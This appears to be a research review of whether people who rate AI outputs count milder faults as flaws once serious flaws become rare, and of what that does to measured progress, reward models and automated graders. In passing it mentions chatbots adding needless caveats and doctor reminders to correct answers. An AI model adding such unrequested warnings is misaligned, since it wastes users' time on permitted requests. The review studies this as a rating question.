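Several researchers have replicated the shift in judgments of dots. Levari co-authored two of the replications, the study of older adults and Lyu and colleagues' experiments without feedback. Mühlbauer, who did not co-author the 2018 paper, replicated the shift in two experiments.

At least one attempt to replicate the effect has reportedly failed. Lukas Roeseler, who nominated the 2018 paper for replication on FORRT's website, wrote in March 2026 that he had reproduced Study 1 but that a student he supervised had failed to replicate it online. Researchers usually use "replicate" for repeating an experiment with new people and "reproduce" for rerunning an analysis on the original data, which can confirm the calculations but not that other people would behave the same way.

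Roeseler's comment gives no sample size or estimate for the student's experiment, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the failure. Online testing alone can't explain it, because Lyu and colleagues also found the shift online. But Lyu and colleagues excluded participants who did not seem to be doing the task properly, and including such people could easily hide a moderate effect.

The nomination means only that a researcher considers the finding important enough to test again and is looking for collaborators. It doesn't mean that the finding has failed or that experts doubt it, and without new data it doesn't support the finding either.

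Summaries of replications also need careful reading. FORRT lists one replication of the women's experiment and accurately labels it "failed", but Clearer Thinking says its result is not strong evidence against the hypothesis.

### Concept creep

Some researchers informally call prevalence-induced concept change "concept creep". The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced that term in 2016 for a different phenomenon, the broadening of harm-related concepts such as abuse, bullying and trauma over decades. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) distinguishes vertical creep, in which a concept comes to include milder cases, from horizontal creep, in which it comes to include new kinds of case.

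The concept of bullying has expanded in both ways. In the 1970s, psychologists used the word for children intentionally and repeatedly mistreating someone with less power. Later they applied it to adults at work and to abuse online (horizontal creep). They also began to include acts that were unintentional, happened once or targeted someone of equal power (vertical creep).

The historical evidence comes mainly from large collections of text. In one analysis of about 800,000 psychology abstracts published between 1970 and 2018, words such as "bullying", "trauma" and "prejudice" became more frequent, and some harm-related concepts became broader. "Addiction", for example, became less closely associated with drugs and more with behaviour such as gaming.

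A meta-analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people using successive editions of the American manual of mental disorders, from 1980 to 2013, found no general loosening of the official criteria. The criteria for some disorders, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, did become more inclusive. Because the same people were assessed under both sets of criteria, this method isolates changes in the criteria better than counting diagnoses over the years.

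Haslam considered falling rates of violence and adversity as one possible cause of concept creep. If serious cases become rarer, people may apply the same word to milder ones, as the students did with dots. Haslam and colleagues give the example of racism, a concept that came to include subtler prejudice as violent bigotry declined. But they also discuss a growing cultural concern with vulnerability, the rights movements of the 1960s and a liberal moral agenda as possible causes. Professional bodies, lobby groups and drug companies may also have influenced psychiatric concepts.

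The laboratory effect is only one possible explanation for concept creep. It could help to explain vertical creep, but the dot experiments included nothing like the extension of "bullying" to a new setting such as the internet. The effect also takes place within one person, whereas concepts can broaden across a society without anyone changing their mind, if younger people learn a broader meaning and gradually replace older people.

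It is also unclear what prevalence means for a whole society. Violence may have become rarer while articles about harm became more common. If people judge how common harm is from what they read, the laboratory effect would predict narrower concepts of harm. To show that rarity caused concepts to broaden, historians would need separate measures of how often serious cases occurred, how often people encountered them and when the meaning changed.

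The same caution applies to people who rate AI outputs. Their concept of a flaw might broaden because public concern about AI has grown, for example, rather than because serious errors have become rare.

### From one session to several years

Prevalence changes very quickly in the experiments. In the women's study, each picture took roughly two seconds, so all 800 took less than half an hour. Sean Devine himself noted in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization* (Dolan, 2022) that the participants made rapid decisions one after another, whereas real changes in prevalence are slow and real decisions have higher stakes. He called it "a big inferential leap" to explain broad social change by this mechanism.

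Longer exposure could make the shift larger, because people would have more time to forget the earlier mix of examples, or smaller, because judgements made hours or days apart may hardly influence each other. Wolfe's experiment with skin lesions can't show how long the widening lasts, because people who got no feedback hardly shifted.

A shift in threshold could still affect a comparison between years even if it disappeared overnight. Suppose a rater's threshold depends only on the last few dozen answers she rated and returns to its starting point every night. If she sees many serious errors each day this year and hardly any next year, her threshold could fall again every morning next year. She would then judge the two years' answers by different standards.

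This argument depends on judgements following one another closely, so it is more plausible for someone who rates hundreds of short answers a day than for a specialist who spends an hour on each report. It also assumes that a rater's threshold shifts despite guidelines and long experience, which a single session with students can't test. The laboratory experiments are therefore a reason to look for such a shift in people who rate AI outputs over months, but they don't show how large it would be.

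## Do people who rate AI outputs change what they count as a flaw?

Raters often change what they count as a flaw, but nobody seems to have shown that they do so because flaws have become rarer. No published study appears to have followed the same raters, under the same guidelines, while serious flaws became rare and then had them rate old outputs again. Indirect evidence comes from public votes, from people who revise their criteria as they grade, and from professionals who mark errors in machine translations, but much of it has other explanations.

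A direct test could copy Study 7 of the 2018 experiments, with AI answers in place of research proposals. The share of seriously flawed answers would fall from a third to a twentieth for one group of raters and stay the same for another. Both groups would rate a few answers at the start and again later, without being told about the repeats. If only the first group flagged more of these answers the second time, the likely cause would be that flawed answers had become rarer.

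### Harsher votes on unchanged models

The largest body of evidence comes from Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes on pairs of unchanged models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters rejected both answers more often in 2024 than in 2023. They did not know which models they were judging, so a model's fading reputation can't explain the increase.

One possible reason is that people form and revise their expectations as they use AI systems, so an answer that once satisfied them later disappoints them. This differs slightly from prevalence-induced concept change, because a visitor's expectations could rise after she uses a better chatbot at work, even if the answers she sees on the Arena are as mixed in quality as before.

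On the Arena, voters' experience outside the site and the mix of answers on it probably changed at the same time. Better models joined the site during those months, so an old model's answers dropped in rank among the answers a regular visitor saw. Range-frequency theory predicts that this drop alone would make voters judge those answers more harshly. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need voters whose experience outside the site changed while the mix on the site did not, or the reverse.

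The votes also don't record what was wrong with an answer. A voter who clicks "both are bad" may have found an invented fact or may dislike bullet points. We therefore can't tell whether voters began to object to milder flaws or to new kinds of flaw.

### Old items in disguise

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* did use anchor items. Two annotators labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language technology. They marked a use "annoying" if it annoyed them for any reason, and otherwise "legitimate" or "unsure". Some uses came from 2019, before researchers commonly wrote with language models, and the others from 2026, when many probably did. The annotators did not see the year of each use.

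The annotators worked through two batches of 500 items. In each batch, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers, so each annotator labelled 80 items twice.

| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated items that got the same label | 61 of 80 | 67 of 80 |
| Changed to "annoying" | 3 | 2 |
| Changed from "annoying" | 4 | 0 |
| 2026 uses called annoying, first batch | 11.5% | 5.6% |
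| 2026 uses called annoying, second batch | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| 2019 uses called annoying, first batch | 0 of 143 | 0 of 144 |
| 2019 uses called annoying, second batch | 4 of 100 | 0 of 99 |

The repeated items show no clear drift. Most of the changed labels moved between "legitimate" and "unsure", as one would expect from people who had no firm view of the item. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* similarly distinguishes raters who disagree from raters who have no preference to report. But with only 80 items, the first annotator's rate of "annoying" labels could have risen by about five percentage points, a relative increase of nearly 50%, without the repeats revealing it.

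The second annotator did the two batches on different days, and their rate was flat within each batch but nearly doubled from one to the next. The repeats also do not seem to cover this period, the only one with a change, because each item reappeared within its own batch. It is therefore unknown whether the annotator would have judged the first batch more harshly on the second day.

This did not test the effect of rarity. The researchers knew of the 2018 experiments and kept some 2019 uses in the second batch so that the mix would not become too lopsided. Papers from 2026 supplied about 70% of the first batch and 80% of the second, so annoying uses became slightly more common. If this had any effect, it should have made the annotators a little more lenient. The second annotator became stricter instead, but such a small change in the mix would not have moved anyone's threshold much.

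The first annotator's results show that a stable total can hide a change in which uses are flagged. This person found almost exactly the same share of 2026 uses annoying in both batches. However, 17% of the annoying uses in the first batch were in sentences whose main subject was "we", compared with 41% in the second. Among the legitimate uses, the figure stayed at 12% to 13%. The researchers had analysed the first batch before the second was rated, so the annotator may have learned to notice a pattern that was previously overlooked.

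The same person reported that the phrase became more annoying with every encounter. Psychologists call this sensitisation, a response that grows with repetition. It would make a rater stricter about a flaw she sees often, whereas prevalence-induced concept change makes her stricter when flaws are rare. Both could occur with AI outputs, where stock phrases and needless caveats can remain common while serious errors disappear. A rater who starts to flag those phrases and caveats may have lowered her threshold for flaws, or she may have grown more annoyed by them through repetition.

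### Criteria that change during grading

People also revise their standards when they have just begun to grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They observed it in nine software practitioners who were trying EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs.

The model's task was to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets, though one participant switched to a different task. Participants chose criteria for a good output, with suggestions from another model, and gave individual outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down. EvalGen then kept the automatic checks that best matched their grades. Each session lasted about an hour.

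Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began with the rule that every entity in an output must be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require this of only most entities. Another participant noticed that some outputs kept the hashtag in front of a name and others dropped it, and had to decide whether either was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said.

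The new criteria resemble horizontal concept creep. The change to the proper-noun rule instead narrowed what counted as a flaw, since outputs that had failed now passed. This could be the reverse of prevalence-induced concept change, with a category narrowing because its instances are common, or the participants may simply have realised that their first rule was unrealistic. The study can't separate these explanations because Shankar and colleagues did not vary how many outputs were bad and had no comparison group.

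Criteria drift and prevalence-induced concept change should also occur at different times. If people revise their criteria because they are still working out what they want, they should make fewer revisions as they gain experience. One participant thought that people should look at at least 20 outputs before choosing any criteria. But a shift caused by flaws becoming rarer could happen even to a rater with years of experience, whenever a better model arrives. Hour-long sessions are too short to show whether criteria settle down.

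A few of the grades suggest that people also resist such changes. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. A rater who remembers her old grades may repeat them even after her standard has changed, so anchor items work only if she doesn't recognise them.

In a company, the revisions may end up in the written guidelines. If raters report a new kind of flaw and their manager adds it to the list, they will flag more flaws because they are following the new instructions, even if their own thresholds for the old flaws stay the same.

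### Marking errors in machine translation

Machine translation is a better place to look for slow change, because researchers have used versions of the MQM scheme for years while the systems improved. Raters label each error they mark with a category, such as grammar or mistranslation, and as major or minor. A formula then calculates a score based mainly on the errors' severity.

If raters' threshold for flaws fell as translations improved, the number of minor errors they marked should have fallen more slowly than the number of major ones, or even risen. But a system that made fewer serious mistakes and just as many small ones could also produce this pattern. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to give the same raters the old translations again years later and see whether they marked more minor errors. No published rating campaign seems to have done this.

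*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) describes MQM as a standard hierarchy of possible errors that its users can cut down or extend, so two campaigns that both use MQM can have different lists of errors. The texts and translators may also differ from year to year.

*GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) reports a kappa between annotators of 0.208 for a 2020 English-to-German campaign and 0.230 for a 2021 one. In the paper's own annotations, kappa ranged from 0.256 for Chinese-to-Hindi to 0.544 for English-to-Chinese, so agreement seems to depend much more on the language pair than on a one-year difference.

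Stable agreement among raters is weak evidence that their threshold for flaws is stable, because kappa measures how much raters agree with each other, not how strict they are. If they all became stricter by the same amount, they could agree just as well as before.

Measuring whether annotators agree with their own earlier ratings comes closer to answering this question. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) had annotators rate some translations twice, using either MQM or a simpler scheme without error categories. The annotators were more consistent with themselves under the simpler scheme. But a consistency score doesn't distinguish between marking an error that was previously left unmarked and no longer marking one that was. Detecting a shift in threshold requires counting these changes separately.

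*MQM Re-Annotation* provides such a count, though over a short period. Eighteen professional translators marked errors in news translations from Chinese to English or from English to German. They later reviewed translations with errors already marked, without knowing whether the marks were their own, another rater's or an automatic system's.

| Source of the earlier marks | Deleted | Added | Net change in number of errors |
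|---|---|---|---|
| The same rater | 10.9% / 10.2% | 30.1% / 41.0% | +19.2% / +30.8% |
| Another rater | 25.3% / 20.9% | 59.2% / 54.6% | +33.9% / +33.7% |
| An automatic system | 28.7% / 24.9% | 173.8% / 202.1% | +145.1% / +177.2% |

Each cell gives the figure for Chinese to English, then English to German, as a percentage of the earlier marks. When raters reviewed their own work, they marked about a fifth more errors in one language pair and almost a third more in the other. The translations, the scheme and the raters were the same both times. An employer who introduced a second pass would see a jump of this size and might wrongly blame the translation system.

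The researchers think that most of these errors were real, rather than a result of raters becoming pickier on the second pass, mainly because separate groups of raters agreed more closely after re-annotation. One measure of agreement compares which characters the raters marked, and it could have risen partly because everyone marked more text. But the raters also agreed more often on which of two translations was better. For English to German, this agreement rose from 0.572 to as much as 0.659.

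So extra attention can raise the error count considerably even if the rater's threshold stays the same. This matters for long campaigns because, as translations improve, raters may have more time for each remaining error. If a text used to contain ten obvious mistakes and now contains one, a rater who spends the same time on it can look harder at everything else. She would then notice and mark more small errors, even if she had always considered them errors.

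### Errors that raters let through

People who check mostly correct outputs can also report too few flaws. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained language models at OpenAI to critique other models' work. These critics identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". The raters had evidently missed the errors, tolerated them or lacked the knowledge to recognise them.

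This shows that people miss some errors even when they check seriously, but it doesn't show that they miss them because the errors are rare. To show that, we would need to know how often the same raters missed such errors when they were more common. Also, if developers remove the easy-to-find errors first, hard-to-find ones will make up a growing share of those that remain, so a rater's miss rate could rise even if her ability to spot errors and her threshold for what counts as one stayed the same.

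A rater's opinion of AI can also matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had suggested and corrected the ones they thought were wrong. Those with a more negative attitude towards AI changed more labels, including more that had been right, but they also left fewer errors uncorrected and were more accurate overall.

More than half of the annotators did not answer the questions about their attitudes, so this comparison covers only a minority, and it compares different people at a single point in time. Still, it suggests another explanation for a rise in flags over time. If raters as a group become more suspicious of AI, or if a company hires raters who are more suspicious, they will flag more outputs, both good and bad. The response curve would shift just as it would if the threshold had moved because flaws became rare.

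Distressing work might have a similar effect, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters who work under the same stressful conditions may shift together. If a model stops producing violent or abusive text, its raters see fewer serious flaws and also have a less upsetting job. If their standards then changed, it would be hard to tell whether the drop in serious flaws or the less upsetting work had caused the change.

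When raters share a tendency to miss rare cases, adding more raters may not help. Epping and colleagues showed this using data from an experiment in which students looked for blast cells in images of blood cells. The students knew the share of blasts but got no feedback. When only 10% of the cells were blasts, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

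This is because, if each person independently recognises a blast with probability p, a majority of three recognises it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This is higher than p when p is above one half and lower when p is below it. At p = 0.489, it is about 0.484. In the same experiments, voting did reduce misses when 25% or 50% of the cells were blasts, because the students then recognised most of the blasts.

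These figures come from judgments of cells, so they don't transfer to chatbot answers. But if most raters overlook an error in an AI output, a majority vote will likewise record the output as sound.

### AI critics and the number of flags

Employers increasingly have reason to expect more flags because AI systems now point out flaws to raters. McAleese and colleagues tested such systems, which they call critics, on code containing errors made by language models. People preferred the critics' comments to human-written ones in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

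If a company gives its raters such a critic, their sensitivity should improve and the number of flags should rise. A better model could easily arrive at the same time, since the same technical progress produces both.

But critics also flag bugs that don't exist. A rater who accepts these false alarms will mark more sound outputs as flawed, along with more flawed ones, as she would if her threshold for flaws had dropped. McAleese and colleagues found that people working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so human raters do filter out some of the false alarms.

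In one test, *MQM Re-Annotation* planted false errors, labelled as major, among the real marks given to translators. On average, the translators deleted 82.3% of the planted errors for Chinese to English and 70.8% for English to German, and left 12.8% and 24.8% unchanged. Raters varied widely, and one left 78.8% of the planted errors unchanged. A critic's effect on the flag count may therefore depend heavily on who is using it.

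AI suggestions don't always raise the count, either. In the translation study, people working from scratch marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems did. When raters corrected and completed the automatic marks, the totals were about 2.5 and 2.8 times the systems' own, roughly what people marked without help. The automatic marks did bring raters' judgements closer to those of people who had reviewed human marks, so they seem to have improved the marking without inflating the count.

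Those systems used GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are now old. A newer critic that lists every conceivable fault could well have a larger effect. To find out, a company would have to compare ratings of the same outputs with and without the critic before comparing ratings from different years.

### Faults that an audit can name

Sometimes people discover flaws late that were there all along and that anyone can verify, so a late discovery doesn't always mean that standards have moved. One example is SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that gives AI models programming tasks and grades their solutions with automatic tests. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

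In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of these tasks were broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject correct solutions. Others check too little and can let incomplete solutions pass. In other tasks, the instructions mislead the model or omit a requirement that the tests enforce.

An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined them by reading the code and running the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task, forming their own opinion before they looked at the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, or 34.1%.

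Unlike a needless caveat, a fault of this kind doesn't depend on the auditor's taste. Anyone who doubts that a test is too strict can write a correct solution and see it fail. The fault was also in the task from the beginning, when models failed most of the benchmark and nobody had much reason to look for it. As failures become rarer, auditors have time to examine each one closely, so they will find more faults even if their idea of a fault hasn't changed.

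OpenAI also says that such faults have become easier to detect because better models can inspect the tasks in more depth. In signal detection theory, this would be greater sensitivity, as with the AI critics. The growing number of known faults therefore doesn't show that auditors have become stricter about benchmarks.

Judgement still plays some part. The engineers found more broken tasks than the agents did, and the largest difference was in tests that check too little. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Every set of tests leaves something unchecked, so reviewers need a threshold for how much is too much. They have less room to disagree about a test that rejects a correct solution.

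The engineers also saw only tasks that the filter had already flagged, and they judged 87% of those to be broken. OpenAI doesn't report that the same engineers reviewed the other 445 tasks, so we don't know how often they would have called an unflagged task broken, or how many faults the filter missed. If the audit had included some unflagged tasks, it could have measured the engineers' false alarms as well as their hits.

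The history of these benchmarks might make an outsider suspect that the standard for a faulty task has shifted. OpenAI had already tried to remove faulty tasks when it published an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. It gave up on that benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. One problem with the earlier benchmark was new, since its tasks had increasingly leaked into models' training data. Anyone can check whether the other faults were there from the start by looking at the original tasks. In contrast, rereading last year's chatbot answers can show that a rater has changed her mind about a preachy tone, but not which of her verdicts was right.

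## What would a shifting flaw threshold do to measured progress and to training?

A falling flaw threshold would hide some or all of a chatbot's progress from anyone who counts flags, and a rising one would exaggerate it. Either could also affect training, because developers fit reward models and automated graders to raters' judgements. Nobody has yet shown that rarity moves the thresholds of people who rate AI outputs, so most of this section is hypothetical.

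### How much progress could a shift hide?

Suppose each answer a chatbot gives has a severity score, a single number for how bad its flaws are. The scores follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation 1, and a rater flags every answer whose severity is above her threshold t. Then

share flagged = 1 − Φ(t − m),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe any real chatbot.

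At first m is 0 and t is 1, so the rater flags 15.9% of answers. The developers then improve the chatbot until m is −1.

| | m | t | Answers flagged | What the tally suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot | 0 | 1 | 15.9% | |
| New chatbot, same threshold | −1 | 1 | 2.3% | The true improvement |
| New chatbot, lower threshold | −1 | 0.5 | 6.7% | A smaller improvement |
| New chatbot, much lower threshold | −1 | 0 | 15.9% | No improvement |
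| New chatbot, higher threshold | −1 | 1.5 | 0.6% | A larger improvement |

The share of answers flagged depends only on the difference between t and m, so it stays the same if the threshold falls by as much as the average severity does. The measured improvement is then zero, even though answers with a severity above 2 have gone from 1 in 44 to 1 in 740. If the threshold falls by only half as much, the drop in flags is about a third smaller than it would be with a fixed threshold.

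The last row corresponds to the low-prevalence effect, with the rater passing nearly three-quarters of the answers she would once have flagged.

Harder prompts can produce the same percentage of flagged answers as a lower threshold. Meta gave annotators more complex prompts as Llama 3 improved, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). If harder prompts in the example cancelled half the improvement, m would be −0.5. With t still at 1, the rater would flag 6.7% of answers, the same as if her threshold had dropped to 0.5 with no change in the prompts.

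Votes on Chatbot Arena offer a rough real-world parallel. Chen and colleagues estimate that a model drawn from the August 2024 votes would score about 78% against one drawn from May 2023. Yet the share of all votes that were "both are bad" went from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. On pairs of unchanged models, that share rose by 17.8 percentage points over the same period. Without that rise, only about 3% of the August 2024 votes would have been "both are bad". This estimate assumes that voters became harsher towards newer models by the same amount, and part of the rise could come from closer reading.

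### Drift without a mistake

If the rater's threshold drops from 1 to 0.5, her verdict changes only for answers with a severity between those values, which make up 4.4% of the new chatbot's answers. A supervisor who checks 50 of her judgements will find about two such answers.

Suppose an AI answers a question about headaches correctly but ends with a needless reminder to see a doctor. A rater flags the answer because the reminder wastes the reader's time, though last year she would have passed it because the reminder does no harm. Both judgments are reasonable, so her supervisor has no grounds to overrule either. The error arises only when a manager compares the two years' tallies as if her standard had stayed the same.

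Ordinary quality checks can miss a shifting threshold, because raters whose thresholds fall together still agree with each other and pass tests that contain only clear cases.

Levari and colleagues suggest that people working to reduce a problem can overlook their own success in this way because they "view each new instance in the decreasingly problematic context" they have created.

Even a reversed verdict on the same answer is weak evidence of drift. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of chatbot answers and judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time (17 of 29 pairs) when they had called it slightly better. Because people often change their minds about close calls, a manager can recognise drift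 only if verdicts on many similar answers from both periods change mostly in one direction.

### Choosing the better of two answers

A shared shift in threshold doesn't change the choices of raters who pick the less severely flawed of two answers. An answer with a severity of 0.3 beats one with a severity of 0.8 whether the threshold t is 1 or 0.

The 2024 Arena votes fit this. Over 7.4 months, "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs rose by about 14 percentage points, while the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend (the 95% interval for the total change runs from −1.9 to 1.9 points). That share had fallen during 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of early models. Chen and colleagues note that a stable average can hide opposite changes in individual pairs.

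Flag counts are also partly protected from drift if raters judge both chatbots in the same period. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* points out that when items appear in random order, drift affects all groups alike, so comparisons between groups are safer than absolute rates. But the size of the difference can still change. In the example, a rater with a threshold of 1 flags 15.9% of the old chatbot's answers and 2.3% of the new one's. With a threshold of 0, she flags 50% and 15.9%. The new chatbot gets fewer flags both times, but the gap grows from 14 percentage points to 34.

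People may also be better at ranking answers when they compare them directly. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators judged outputs that the researchers had designed to have a known order of quality. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.91 with that order when they compared outputs and 0.15 when they scored them against a rubric, and comparing took less than half as long. The study did not test whether the judgments were stable over time.

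Absolute scores don't always rank items badly, though. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of research papers. Comparing papers worked better than scoring them one by one, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers corrected for where the scores fell on the scale. A threshold shift causes the same kind of problem because it moves the cut-off without changing the order of the items.

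Comparing two answers can't show whether either is good enough. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a chatbot that Meta developed for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before the public launch, people preferred each new version to the previous one in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. These figures suggest slow progress, but a manager can't tell from them how many answers are still flawed.

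Ratings from different times also stop being comparable if raters change how much weight they give each quality. Suppose a rater judges severity as w × (tone flaws) + (1 − w) × (factual flaws). Answer A has a factual flaw of 2 and no tone flaw. Answer B has no factual flaw, but its preachy tone counts as a tone flaw of 3.

| Weight on tone (w) | Severity of A | Severity of B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
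| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | B |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | A |

When she puts more weight on tone, her choice flips even though no threshold is involved. Raters who rarely see factual errors might start to put more weight on tone, though this is a conjecture.

Companies also deliberately change how much weight raters give to particular flaws. After one version of Meta's chatbot used too many emojis, Nie and colleagues adjusted the annotation guidelines. Raters following the new guidelines could reasonably reverse an earlier choice between the same two answers.

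A threshold can still affect which answer a rater picks if she counts flaws instead of weighing overall severity. Suppose the first answer has one flaw of severity 2 and the second has three flaws of severity 0.6. With a threshold of 1, she counts one flaw in the first answer and none in the second, so she picks the second. If her threshold drops to 0.5, she counts all three flaws in the second answer and picks the first.

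Style can influence comparisons too. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested language models that were told to judge only whether answers followed instructions. Assertive, wordy or flattering answers swayed the models more when they compared answers than when they scored each one separately. The models also tended to pick a winner when two answers were equally good. People may behave differently, but as chatbots improve and more pairs are nearly equal in substance, style could decide more of people's choices too.

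### Reward models trained on mixed standards

Suppose developers pool equal numbers of yes-or-no labels from a year when raters' threshold was 1 and a year when it was 0. Raters in both years flagged answers above 1 and passed those below 0, but they passed answers between 0 and 1 in the first year and flagged them in the second. A reward model trained without the labels' dates will therefore learn that any answer between 0 and 1 has a 50% chance of being flagged.

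This is partly useful, because the pooled labels separate answers into three levels of quality instead of two. But if developers use a fixed cut-off, such as rejecting every answer with more than a 50% chance of a flag, the standard depends on how many labels they happened to collect each year. Answers in the middle level have a 40% chance of a flag and pass if 60% of the labels come from the first year, but they have a 60% chance and fail if only 40% do.

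Nie and colleagues used a fixed cut-off in training. A reward model scored several candidate answers to each prompt, and they kept the best one only if its score reached a preset level. Their reward model learned mainly from comparisons, so it would not have had this exact problem. Chen and colleagues warn that pooling absolute labels from different periods mixes standards, which may help a developer follow what users want now but adds noise if the target is meant to stay fixed.

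The labels could also mislead a reward model if each year's raters saw only that year's chatbot. At a severity of 0.5, raters passed the old chatbot's answers but flagged the new one's. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalise phrases typical of the new chatbot, even though its answers are no worse. This is an inference from the example, not a documented case.

For comparisons, developers typically use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a reward r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

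p = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The difference in reward is therefore the log-odds of the preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use this formula to work out how a shared change in raters' preferences would affect training. If a share f of the judgements comes from raters whose probability of preferring A has changed by δ, the overall probability changes by fδ. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't remove this change.

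In one of their illustrative cases, 20% of judgements shift by 15 percentage points. This turns an even split between A and B into 53% to 47% in favour of A, and the difference in reward grows from 0 to 0.12. When developers train the chatbot on these rewards, they also penalise it for departing from its original behaviour. With a penalty of strength λ, training multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by e^(0.12/λ) in the ideal case. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

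Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk were writing about strained raters, and nobody has measured these quantities when the cause is rarer flaws, but the arithmetic applies to any cause. A threshold shift leaves δ at zero if raters simply choose the less flawed answer, but a change in how they weigh tone and facts makes δ nonzero.

When raters' preferences conflict, a single reward has to combine them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning combines them by Borda count, which ranks an answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the same connection.

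Suppose 60% of comparisons come from earlier raters, who prefer A to B and B to C, and 40% from later raters, who prefer B to C and C to A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%, so B gets the highest reward. Without C in the data, A would get the highest reward. An alternative that neither group likes best can therefore change which answer the chatbot learns to give.

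*MiCRo* (2025) instead fits a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models, because a single reward can't capture the preferences of different groups of people. Developers could in principle treat labels from different years as if they came from different groups, but they would still have to decide which year's preferences the chatbot should follow.

Nie and colleagues report that a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of choices in that month's batch of stored conversations, but only 56% to 58% in the next three batches. For conversations that annotators held live, it predicted 61% of choices in the September batch and 50% to 51% in the later ones, about the same as random guessing.

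The later results suggest that this was not preference drift, although it looks like it. After training on all four batches, the newest reward model predicted 74.2% of the choices in the September batch of stored conversations. If raters had reversed their preferences between similar answers, learning the new choices should have made the model worse at predicting the old ones. Nie and colleagues attribute the lack of conflict between old and new choices to keeping the annotation guidelines largely consistent. The conversations or the chatbot's answers had probably changed more than the raters' preferences. Still, a large reward model might identify which batch a conversation came from and learn separate preferences for each. Comparisons between answers are also weak evidence of whether the flaw threshold shifted.

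*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) offers a training method for preferences that change over time and tests it on drift that the researchers constructed. Its experiments also include an alternative that uses only recent labels, which suits a developer who wants to follow users' current preferences. But if raters have become stricter only because serious flaws are rare, this alternative would discard the labels made under the original standard.

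A small change in how raters weigh tone and facts would reverse close choices most easily. Developers already discard some of these comparisons for other reasons. For Llama 3, for example, they excluded pairs of similar answers from training. This should limit the effect of such a change, but fewer clear choices remain to learn from as chatbots improve. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that, as the models improved over 14 weekly batches, annotators increasingly rated one answer only negligibly better than the other or were unsure.

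### Automated graders

Developers also use language models to grade outputs and adjust these graders to match human ratings. If they refit the grader to the latest labels, its threshold shifts with the raters'. In the example where t falls to 0, raters and grader both flag 15.9% of the new chatbot's answers. A manager might take their agreement as independent evidence that the chatbot has not improved, but the grader agrees only because it was refitted to labels that reflect the raters' new standard.

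A grader left unchanged since the first year would flag only 2.3%. Developers who treat human ratings as the truth would probably blame the grader for disagreeing with the raters and recalibrate it, which would remove their best evidence that the raters' standard had moved.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that moving the threshold changed absolute scores but hardly affected their rank order. It recommends calibrating automated scores to human ones but warns that this requires a stable human baseline. It describes calibration as reasonable where annotators agree, but raters whose thresholds drift together would also agree.

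A grader can also change what raters see. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) notes, as a limitation of its method, that a classifier could trigger prevalence-induced concept change in raters by altering how common certain items are. Suppose a company uses a grader to filter out flawed answers before raters see them. The raters then start to flag milder flaws, the company refits the grader to their labels, and the grader filters out those answers too. If this cycle continued, a team that planned to train until raters flagged fewer than 5% of answers might never finish.

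### When is a stricter standard worth having?

If the rater's threshold falls to 0 in the example, 86% of the answers she flags are ones she would have passed before. Whether that is a problem depends on why she now objects to them.

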